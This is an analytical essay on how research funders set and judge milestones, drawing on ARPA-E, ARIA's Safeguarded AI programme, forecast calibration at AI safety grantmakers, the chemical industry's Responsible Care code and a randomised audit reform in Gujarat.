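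An extreme target may still be worth setting, since it can push a team to attempt something it would never have proposed for a safer one. But the funder can't also use that target to judge whether the team is good, and needs intermediate evidence instead. A battery team that will probably never reach the final price might still be able to show by month nine that its cell survives 500 charging cycles. If 70% of strong teams and 30% of weak ones could do this, a failure at month nine would lower the estimated chance that the team is strong to 30%. That is a much larger drop than missing the final price would cause, and it would come while there was still money left to save. Partial results are also useful evidence. A team that misses $250 per kilowatt-hour but reaches $300 has come much closer than one that never got below $700, but the funder can't tell them apart if both are recorded only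 as "missed".

The funder also needs a forecast made before the work began, because afterwards anyone can call a failed milestone a stretch. A single forecast of a 25% chance is compatible with either outcome, so it is hard to check, but a set of forecasts is easier. A programme director who gives each of twenty projects a 25% chance of meeting its main target should expect about five to succeed. If the forecasts were right and the projects were independent, there would be one success or none only about 2% of the time, so a result that poor would suggest that the director had been far too optimistic or had never taken the forecasts seriously. Projects in one programme are not fully independent, since ten battery teams may all depend on the same unproven material, and a reviewer would have to allow for that.

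Directors could protect themselves by forecasting a 5% chance of success for every project, which would excuse almost any failure. But this would be easy to catch if a third of the projects then succeeded, and such a low forecast would be awkward to defend to the head of the agency when asking for $30 million.

### Tolerating early failure

In 2011, the economist Gustavo Manso made an influential argument against holding researchers too strictly to early results. As the National Academies summarise it, short-term contracts with performance-based pay and strict termination rules work well when the goal is to improve a known technology. Exploring new approaches involves wasted effort and many early failures, so it requires tolerance for failure and a long time horizon.

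A research team might have two ways to build a battery. The familiar method has an 80% chance of meeting the first-year milestone, but would at best produce a battery slightly better than those on sale. The new method has a 30% chance of meeting the milestone, but could eventually halve the price. If a miss ends the funding, the team will choose the familiar method, and the funder will get many met milestones but no breakthrough.

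Azoulay and colleagues cite some evidence for Manso's view from an earlier study by Azoulay and others. It compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who could change direction freely, with similarly qualified scientists whose government grants set their aims in advance. The Howard Hughes scientists published more high-impact papers. However, the study covered biomedical scientists, for whom a published discovery is a success in itself, while ARPA-E wants a technology that somebody can eventually sell.

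They answer that ARPA-E explores through its portfolio rather than within each project. Programme directors choose a neglected area, select uncertain projects and accept that many will fail, so the agency can be strict with each project while tolerating failure across the portfolio. The records support the claim about selection. About half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen the proposals with the best review scores, and these projects did as well as the others on short-term measures. But tolerance across the portfolio doesn't protect a team whose own funding may end next quarter. That team can still play safe, most easily by negotiating milestones it already knows how to meet. The low termination rate suggests that ARPA-E was more tolerant in practice than its formal powers imply.

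If teams learn that a missed deadline always brings another six months, they will plan for the later date, and the milestone will have no effect. ARPA-E's average extension of half a year is consistent with both patient management of difficult research and deadlines that nobody took very seriously. Goldstein and Kearney's finding that staff made changes to projects in response to poor performance suggests that missed deadlines were not simply ignored, but the usual response may still have been to grant more time.

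The two concerns conflict less than they appear to. Manso's argument gives a funder a reason to keep paying researchers who fail early, but no reason to ignore the failure or leave the plan unchanged. A funder could promise a team two years of money regardless of the first year's results, and still require the team to explain a missed milestone and drop a method that has not worked.

### Intelligible failure

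The anthropologist Adam Russell, who worked at two such agencies before helping to set up a third, for health research, calls a failure of this useful kind "intelligible failure". His article in Issues in Science and Technology, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, separates technical failures, in which a reasonable attempt did not work, from mistakes. Having no technical failures may itself point to a mistake, because it can mean that the agency has been avoiding risk. Russell proposes that agencies collect programme managers' own predictions of success, estimate the risk of each project, track how often projects fail and carry out post-mortems. By his account, the unofficial consensus is that 5% to 30% of programmes at these agencies should succeed, but that range is so wide that almost any record could be made to fit it.

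For a single milestone, the record can be fairly short. Suppose a battery team aims for $250 per kilowatt-hour, the programme director puts the chance of success at 25%, and the two agree that $400 would justify another year. The team reaches $450 because a coating breaks down when the cell gets hot. A useful record would contain the original forecast and its date, the price the team reached, the evidence about the coating, the director's new estimate of whether the approach can work, and the decision that followed. If the team never tested the coating at the temperature in its own plan, the record should describe that as a mistake. A funder can reasonably be much more lenient about the coating's failure than about the missing test.

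With such a record, one can ask whether the miss changed the project's budget, length or staffing, what the team does next in the laboratory, or how likely the funder or the team thinks the approach is to work. If it changed none of these, the milestone was probably ceremonial. Any change also has to be compared with what would have happened after a hit. If a team received six more months after a miss but would have received them after a hit too, the extension was not a consequence of missing. Funding can also change when no milestone is due, as it did when ARIA, Britain's counterpart to these agencies, cancelled a funding call in AI safety.

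There is reasonably good evidence that milestone results affected ARPA-E's funding decisions. Poor ratings often preceded changes to projects, and nearly all the terminated projects were rated red. The evidence that results changed teams' methods is thinner, since a deleted milestone may mean that the team abandoned a dead end or only that it got an easier target. The evidence that results changed beliefs is weakest. A move from green to yellow does reflect a change in the programme director's opinion, but the ratings are not probabilities, and lowering the target can restore a green rating without anyone becoming more confident in the technology. A change in belief is also the easiest of the three to claim afterwards, since anyone can write that a failure was instructive, even without dated forecasts from before and after the result.

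An extreme target will often fail this test, because missing it should barely change anyone's beliefs and would be an odd reason to cut the budget. The funder should then tie the go/no-go decision to the intermediate milestone and describe the final target as an aspiration. If the contract made the final target a condition for continuing while everyone privately expected to waive it, both sides would learn that the contract's conditions don't mean much.

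Russell expects unwillingness to be a bigger obstacle than technique. An agency that publishes its failure rate invites attack, and these agencies have few career officials to defend them. ARPA-E has more reason than most to be cautious because President Trump has repeatedly tried to eliminate it or starve it of funds, as Hiar reported. The National Academies strongly endorsed the agency in an August 2026 review, but they also want it to communicate more of what it learned from projects that did not achieve their milestones (*ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). ARPA-E could do this without naming any team by publishing, for each programme, how many milestones it expected teams to meet, how many they met, and what its directors did about the rest.

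## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and AI safety grants

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is Britain's counterpart to ARPA-E. It accepts on its home page, *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*, that many of its projects "will fail to meet their target". In 2025 it cancelled an £18 million AI safety award before choosing a recipient, so no grantee had milestones to meet. Private funders of AI safety work are less formal than ARIA, but one has published a comparison of its staff's forecasts about grants with what happened. The ARPA-E assessment has no such comparison.

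### What the programme set out to show

The programme, called Safeguarded AI, has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, thought that developers relied too much on testing. Testers can only try a finite number of questions, Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI*, so a clean result says little about the questions nobody tried. He wanted a guarantee of the form

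P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p, for every C in I

where I is the set of all plausible conditions in which the system might start, and p is a small probability that people have agreed to accept.

To get such a guarantee, Dalrymple proposed a *gatekeeper*. AI models would first help experts write a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as harm. Another AI system would then search for a proof that the controller running the grid stays within the limit, and a much simpler program would check the proof. People would have to audit the description of the grid, because even a valid proof would not ensure safety if the description were wrong.

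ARIA divided the work into three technical areas: tools for writing the models and proofs, machine learning, and applications. Dalrymple thought success in any one would make the programme worthwhile. By the end, he hoped to show an AI system that was better and more robust than existing operations in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

### The £18 million award

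The machine-learning work, Technical Area 2 (TA2), was to produce a controller that had proven safety limits and still outperformed uncertified ones, at least in simulation. The teams working on applications would have built the benchmarks for judging it, so the TA2 researchers would not have evaluated their own work. Because the techniques could also help people misuse AI, ARIA wanted a single, highly secure organisation to do all the TA2 work.

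ARIA planned to choose that organisation in stages. ARIA (2024) made the money conditional on proposals showing credible technical ability and strong governance. In the first phase, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It opened the second phase to everyone on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October.

In the second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), applicants proposed their own technical milestones. The winner would refine and finalise them with ARIA's programme team at the start of the project, then send "light touch" quarterly reports on progress and costs. ARIA also encouraged applicants to list many lines of research, on the understanding that they would drop most of them.

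The call set stricter requirements for measurement. For each of TA2's four technical objectives, applicants had to propose a metric, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already performed on it, and predict how the metric would change over two years. The prediction had to account for general progress in AI as well as the team's own work.

That last requirement addresses a problem that ARPA-E's battery teams rarely face. Suppose ordinary AI models can prove 20% of a set of safety claims when a project starts, and the team promises 60% within two years. If ordinary models reach 57% in that time, the team would need to add only three points to meet a milestone that looked ambitious at signing. Measuring the team against the best tool available on the due date, instead of against a fixed number, would prevent this.

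### Why ARIA stopped

ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the capabilities TA2 was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help, which made a dedicated team much less valuable.

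Dalrymple told two colleagues that it was "more likely than not we'd select zero successful teams". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple recalls that stopping had not occurred to him "so close to applications closing", but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. The interview gives no date for the decision.

The conversation illustrates how little effect a forecast can have by itself. The director already believed the selection would probably fail, but he was still going ahead with it until a colleague with enough authority raised the alternative.

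His explanation may also be incomplete. The 2024 thesis listed as an open question whether TA2 would attract strong enough participants in the UK. The call then asked for a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity, top machine-learning talent and at least £3.6 million of conditional funding from elsewhere, so few organisations can have qualified. The expectation that nobody would be chosen is as consistent with a weak field of applicants as with rapid progress in AI. Dalrymple mentioned only the progress in AI, and ARIA has not published the number of applications or any scores that would help to distinguish the two explanations.

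### The thesis of May 2026

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that she made the changes because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

| | First thesis, 2024 | Revised thesis, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central aim | Show that a gatekeeper can safeguard many valuable uses of AI | Use AI to make mathematical modelling and verification much faster and wider in scope |
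| The £18 million | Machine-learning research | Tools for modelling and verification |
| What counts as success by the end | AI that beats existing operations on performance and robustness in at least one field | "Credible proof points" on consequential systems, and the tools that made them possible |
| First applications | Critical physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity |
| Hoped-for wider effect | A scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is achievable | A more resilient society, and tools that others build on |

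Verifying large pieces of security software is difficult, and the new tools are meant to cover more kinds of system than the old ones, so the new aims are not simply easier. But the test of success is looser, because it is easier to check whether a controller beats the existing one than to say what would not count as a credible proof point. Ammann also expects the most important applications to come after the programme ends, when nobody will be assessing it.

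She plans to adopt "a dynamic stance, regularly recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier". This is sensible given what happened to TA2, because a target fixed in 2024 might be trivial by 2027. But if ARIA recalibrates after seeing a team's results, it could fit the target to them, and the team would never miss. ARIA could avoid this by setting each new target before the work begins and reporting the results against both the old and new targets.

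### Milestones working, or targets moving

ARIA stopped the £18 million award, about 30% of the programme's budget, because of evidence, and that is one important mark of a real decision process. The agency had been preparing the award since 2024, and it would have been less awkward to pick the best available applicant and accept missed milestones. Stopping before the award was also much cheaper than stopping a year into the project would have been. But some applicants had worked unpaid, since full proposals could run to 50 pages and only the first-phase teams had been paid to write them.

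Even so, milestones played no part in this decision. TA2 had none yet, because the winner would have agreed them with ARIA after selection. The director's general view of AI progress changed the decision. The first thesis contained no condition for dropping TA2, such as ordinary models reaching a given score on a proof-writing test, and the interview does not include the earlier forecasts that the models exceeded. A director can nearly always find a trend that makes a difficult target look outdated. Dalrymple's account is credible partly because the trend he cited is well documented, but outsiders cannot check whether he would have kept the award if AI had progressed as he first expected.

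The episode is fairly good evidence that ARIA responds to new information, and also evidence that it can easily change its targets. Both may be desirable in a programme like this one. But a funder with this much freedom could also change its targets to escape an embarrassing failure, and the published record would look much the same.

The cancellation also disrupted milestones in the other technical areas. Under the June 2025 call, the TA2 organisation was to sign off the requirements of the teams building the software tools in May 2026 and receive their code in 2027. By May 2026 there was no TA2 organisation. ARIA must have agreed on other arrangements with those teams, but the revised thesis does not describe them.

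Much of what an outsider would need remains unpublished. In *Reporting and policies*, ARIA promises quarterly figures on its costs, with information on funded projects. Its programme documents give dates for some handovers between teams, but they do not show which milestones each grantee finally agreed to, how likely anyone thought the grantee was to meet them, which ones the grantee met, or which ones ARIA changed and why. ARIA presumably has most of this information, since its grantees report every quarter.

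The programme's latest funding call could produce better evidence. According to ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, teams will use AI to write security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each finished system. The attacks matter because a team can prove a property that is too weak to keep attackers out, which would be a means–ends gap. ARIA says on the same page that it will announce the successful teams from an earlier round "in the coming months".

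### Follow-up at the Long-Term Future Fund

Many AI safety grants are far smaller than ARIA's and go to one or two people. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI and other large-scale risks, has asked grantees for a progress report every six months and uses the reports when they apply again. It has sometimes paid in stages, but one of its managers estimated that agreeing on concrete criteria for each payment could double the time needed to evaluate an application. He was also reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress when nobody had defined satisfactory progress at the start.

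The fund publishes more of its reasoning than most. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reviewed its grants from May 2023 to March 2024 and described several in detail, including the doubts of managers who had opposed them. Two of the managers who examined a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites were not convinced that it met the fund's standard, but it passed a vote.

A few of these reviews also include the results of grants. The fund paid $1,500 for computing time to test whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks would also follow them on hard ones. The researchers found that the models did not naturally do so, and published the result. A master's student who received $40,680 published several papers, graduated early and did not need all the money. The fund also renewed its support for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, while telling its donors that he had not released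 a new video for a year.

These accounts are honest, but nobody could calculate a success rate from them, because Zhang and colleagues chose grants they found interesting and the detailed reviews give no dated milestones or odds of success. Another 13 grantees, who received $529,819 in total, asked for no public report, and 25 others asked for anonymity. Some had good reasons, such as research on biological threats that could help an attacker. Zhang suspects that others just find it annoying to have a public funder.

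### Forecasts checked against outcomes

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has invited its staff to add predictions to their grant recommendations, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach its first milestone within a year. Staff later mark each prediction true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed the results up to March 2022, when staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them. His figures are grouped into wider bands below.

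| Chance that staff gave | Predictions scored | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 15 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 44 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 133 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 151 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 39 | 80% |

Staff were well calibrated, meaning that things they considered 30% likely happened roughly 30% of the time. They did worst when they were nearly certain, with only five of the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence coming true. Readers of the analysis pointed out that the errors at both ends of the scale suggested general overconfidence, and Open Philanthropy agreed after checking further.

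Calibration is only part of accuracy. Someone who said 50% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated here, because about half of the predictions came true, but would have been no help in choosing between grants. Prieto therefore also calculated the *Brier score*, the average of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Nearly all of the remaining error came from low *resolution*, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, on which they scored 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. They knew roughly how often things work out, but not much about which ones would. That is less surprising given that they produced most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

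Open Philanthropy staff gave about half of their predictions (370 of 743) a 50% chance or less, and 35% of those came true. This figure, calculated from the same data, is the most useful one for judging stretch milestones. Very few of these predictions were about bad outcomes, since only 2% of all the predictions were framed that way. Staff therefore often recorded hopes for a grant that they did not expect to be met, which is normal for a funder that takes risks.

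There are reasons to be cautious about the results. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have given themselves the benefit of the doubt. Of the 1,345 predictions that had come due, staff had not marked 602 (45%) as true or false. Most of those scores were overdue, often because the grant was still active and might be renewed, so the unscored predictions could easily have turned out differently from the rest. Staff also wrote their forecasts in the document where they argued for the grant, which gave them some reason to sound confident.

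*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports a similar pattern outside AI at GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health. GiveWell compared 198 forecasts with their outcomes and found that its researchers were slightly too optimistic about events they considered likely. Both the researchers and the organisations they funded were often too optimistic about timelines. Funders can miss milestones too. GiveWell could not score one forecast on time because it had not finished its own analysis by the date it had set.

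There appear to be no systematic data on how often AI safety grantees expect to miss their milestones. Prieto's analysis covers all of Open Philanthropy's causes without separating out AI safety. Many of the predictions concern something other than a grantee's milestone, such as whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Most importantly, they record only what the funder expected, and identifying a stretch milestone also requires the grantee's forecast. If the funder records a 70% chance of meeting a milestone and the grantee privately thinks the chance is 30%, the milestone is closer to a false assurance than a stretch milestone.

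### AI governance and the cost of reporting

Some advisers to donors argue that monitoring is weakest in AI governance, where grantees try to influence laws and officials. Donors may examine a proposal closely before they pay and then never find out what came of it. A think tank can truthfully report 15 papers and 40 meetings without mentioning whether anyone acted on them. It can also hope for ten results and later report only the one that happened. The advisers recommend that the donor agree with the grantee in writing on a few outcomes before paying, have the grantee give a probability for each, and score them all every year.

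Grantees can reply that they do not control legislatures, that laws take years to pass, and that publicly claiming credit can damage their relationships with the officials they advise. People who care about AI safety also disagree about which laws would help. These are good reasons not to treat a defeated bill as a failed grant, but weaker reasons not to record what the grantee was trying to achieve, because an estimate such as a 25% chance of passing a bill already accounts for the legislature's independence.

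How precisely a milestone is worded matters as much as its odds. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that past forecasts about events ten or more years away were often too vague to judge. A milestone such as "Shape the debate on AI regulation" would have the same problem. "A committee adopts our definition of a serious incident by June" is specific enough to judge, though a committee might have adopted the definition anyway.

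Tying money to grantees' stated odds of success can distort those odds. An applicant who honestly puts the chance of success at 30% may lose to one who claims 80%, and a grantee who already has the money may prefer to say 10%. A funder can reduce both temptations by keeping its own forecast and by judging grantees on the accuracy of their odds over several grants, rather than on how many targets they hit.

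The stronger objection is the burden on small teams. Suppose a team of two has four funders, and each wants a quarterly report that takes two days to write. The team would spend 32 days a year on reports, about 7% of its combined working time. If the funders accepted a single annual report on shared indicators, also taking two days, that would fall to under half a percent. Agreeing on the indicators would take some work, but the funders could arrange it more easily than a grantee who depends on all of them. ARIA already scales its requirements and may excuse a smaller project from providing a detailed plan or a risk register.

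Recording odds adds very little to this burden, as Open Philanthropy's hurried forecasts show. Checking the results properly takes much longer, and for grants of a few thousand dollars it could cost more than it is worth. A fund with 200 small grants could instead collect a one-line forecast for each and investigate 20 of them, chosen at random after the work is finished so that grantees would not know in advance which ones it would pick. The fund could publish the totals without naming anyone.

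## Self-regulation and audits in polluting industries

Outsiders can more easily judge whether a company kept a promise when they can measure the result, and pollution is easier to measure than AI safety or early-stage research. Two cases are unusually well documented. American chemical companies wrote their own environmental code in 1989, and researchers later compared the emissions of members and non-members. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, economists changed how auditors were chosen and paid at a random half of the factories, then had a second team repeat the measurements.

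### What Responsible Care required

The 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

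Members adopted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes covered how companies managed pollution but not how much they could emit. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive.

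The association could revoke a company's membership but had never expelled one for failing to meet its requirements. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the restraint, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

A code without penalties could still work, because executives might be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and companies could learn from one another how to cut waste. But the code could also attract heavy polluters that wanted cover. Outsiders would struggle to tell them from careful companies, and after an accident they could cite their membership as evidence that they had not been negligent. Members should have cut their emissions faster than other companies if the code worked, and more slowly if it mainly provided cover.

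### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox could test this because American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic releases to the government since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Total weight would be a poor measure of pollution, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the size of spill that requires an emergency response, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then used each plant's number of employees and line of business to estimate how much it would normally emit:

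relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

After standardising the results, they averaged them across each company's plants. A company with a positive score was dirtier than similar companies.

Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members. They also operated in dirtier lines of business and polluted more than other companies in the same line. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The gap was modest, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' annual improvement.

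After the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore truthfully report a large reduction even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

### Who chose to join

Companies chose whether to join, so differences between members and non-members may not be effects of the programme. If companies with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, they might have improved slowly even though the programme was useful to them. If companies that already planned to cut emissions joined for the publicity, the programme would look better than it was.

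King and Lenox partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The gap was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Few companies changed status, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

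Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to isolate the programme's effect by looking for plants that became members for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. For example, if local pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its Louisiana plant also becomes a member, although nothing about that plant prompted the decision. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme comes closer to a randomised experiment. The method uses the circumstances of a company's other plants as an *instrumental variable*.

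An early version of their analysis, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution relative to plant size. Some of its estimates showed members' toxic air pollution 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable plants. The version published in 2013 used a larger sample and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would offset between three and four years of that decline.

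The simple averages in the early version suggest the opposite. From 1990 to 2000, air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% a year among non-members. A trade association could have quoted those figures as proof that the programme worked. But federal rules were forcing many plants to cut hazardous air pollution whether or not they were members, and dirtier companies may have had more to cut.

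The 15.9% estimate assumes that pressure on one plant does not directly affect pollution at its owner's other plants. The method would make the programme look better than it was if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, and worse if Dow neglected Louisiana to make improvements in New Jersey. The failure to find a benefit is therefore more secure than the estimate of how much harm the programme did.

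### What the comparison shows

These studies measured emissions, so they cannot show whether members skipped the management practices or carried them out without reducing pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that researchers disagree about voluntary pollution programmes, and that some have found them quite effective.

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that participation improved safety. This is possibly because a serious accident at one company damages the reputation of all of them, as Bhopal did, so members had reason to press one another on safety. Routine emissions attract less attention. If this is right, compliance with the programme could have been real for accidents and nominal for pollution, and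 a single overall verdict would hide the difference.

King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which twice gave its own assessments to the government regulator. One of those cases led to a shutdown.

The chemical industry eventually brought in outside verifiers. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Yosie defended Responsible Care by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. He also cited Responsible Care's recognition at a United Nations summit in Johannesburg. The verification was relevant to the criticism, but the recognition was not, because a programme created partly to improve an industry's image could win praise without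 reducing pollution. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King mentions a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care.

In 2005 Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* uses this change to test certification, comparing accidents among members and similar non-members before and after it, across 1,460 facilities. Other reforms made around the same time make it hard to isolate the effect of certification in such a comparison. Certification helps only if the certifier is willing to report bad news, which may depend on who pays the certifier.

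### Auditors paid by the factories

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a certified third-party auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. An audit team could take on only 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

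The regulator, the auditors and the plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that in practice nobody trusted the reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements. The regulator barely examined the reports because it thought they were inaccurate. The industry went to court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the audits.

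### The four changes

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. No plant chose its group, so the experiment avoids the main difficulty in evaluating Responsible Care.

**Random assignment of auditors.** Under the ordinary system, an auditor who reported a violation could lose the client, and one known for leniency could attract more clients. In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace the auditor to get a better report.

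**Payment from a common pool.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a small profit. The payment did not depend on the plant's approval, though a plant could still offer a bribe.

Staff from engineering colleges visited plants without warning to check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. A plant's pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. But an honest auditor's readings should be above the repeat readings about as often as below them, so consistently lower readings suggest bias.

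**Pay for accuracy.** In the second year the researchers scored each auditor against the repeat measurements. For each pollutant, they calculated

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

and averaged the results for water and air. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000, so rewarding accuracy did not raise the total paid in fees.

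### How often auditors falsely reported compliance

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where the auditors had not expected a check. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it.

The auditors also placed 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Without the repeat readings, the clustering would not prove that the auditors invented figures, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply. Outsiders had no repeat measurement to check xAI's score, which was just under its honesty limit.

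The table covers all the pollutants. The last three rows are calculated from the study's results, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat readings within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of all readings | 28.8% | 5.4% |
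| Share of violations reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a compliant report | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance of real compliance after such a report, starting from 50% | 61% | 88% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and a clean audit under the reformed system was fairly strong evidence of compliance. Under the ordinary system, it was only slightly better evidence than an AI company's published system card would be, given the illustrative figures used earlier.

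Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group, where honesty no longer threatened their income and somebody might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The plants, rather than the auditors, may have caused some of the discrepancy. Plants knew when the auditor would visit and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, but the repeat visits were unannounced. That would explain some low readings, but it does not easily explain why so many were just below the limit.

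### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and there was no clear effect on air pollution. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate partly reflects a few very high readings in the ordinary group. Capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

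The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold. Honest audits therefore put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of these penalties, and a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to change.

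By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The estimate leaves out some of the plants' costs and relies on uncertain values for the harm from pollution.

### The package and its parts

The four changes together made audits more honest and reduced pollution, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed because every plant in the reformed group received all four. With only 473 plants, testing each change separately would have produced estimates too imprecise to be useful.

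The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group suddenly rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary group. Auditors had been reporting too little pollution, so their reports probably became more accurate. But the bonus was not randomised, and it began at the same time as a new allocation of auditors to plants, which might also have affected the results.

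There is even less evidence on repeat measurement. At plants under the ordinary system, auditors reported more accurately if the colleges had recently checked another of their clients, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too. There is no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or the common pool.

The changes probably work best together. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would continue to attract business despite occasional checks. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still be tempted to skip the measurements, and one who was paid more but never checked could skip them and keep the extra money. A reformer who adopted only the cheapest of the four changes could not expect the 80% reduction.

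The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period auditors might begin to collude with the people checking them. They suggest that assignments might need to last longer than a year in financial auditing, where learning a client's accounts takes time.

### Limits for AI safety frameworks

A second tester can repeat an AI evaluation, much as the colleges repeated a pollution reading, if they have the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same tools. xAI's honesty score would be fairly easy to check this way. But even an accurate score may reveal little about the danger, because it is only indirect evidence about a disaster that may never happen, whereas a factory's emissions are the harm the regulator wants to reduce.

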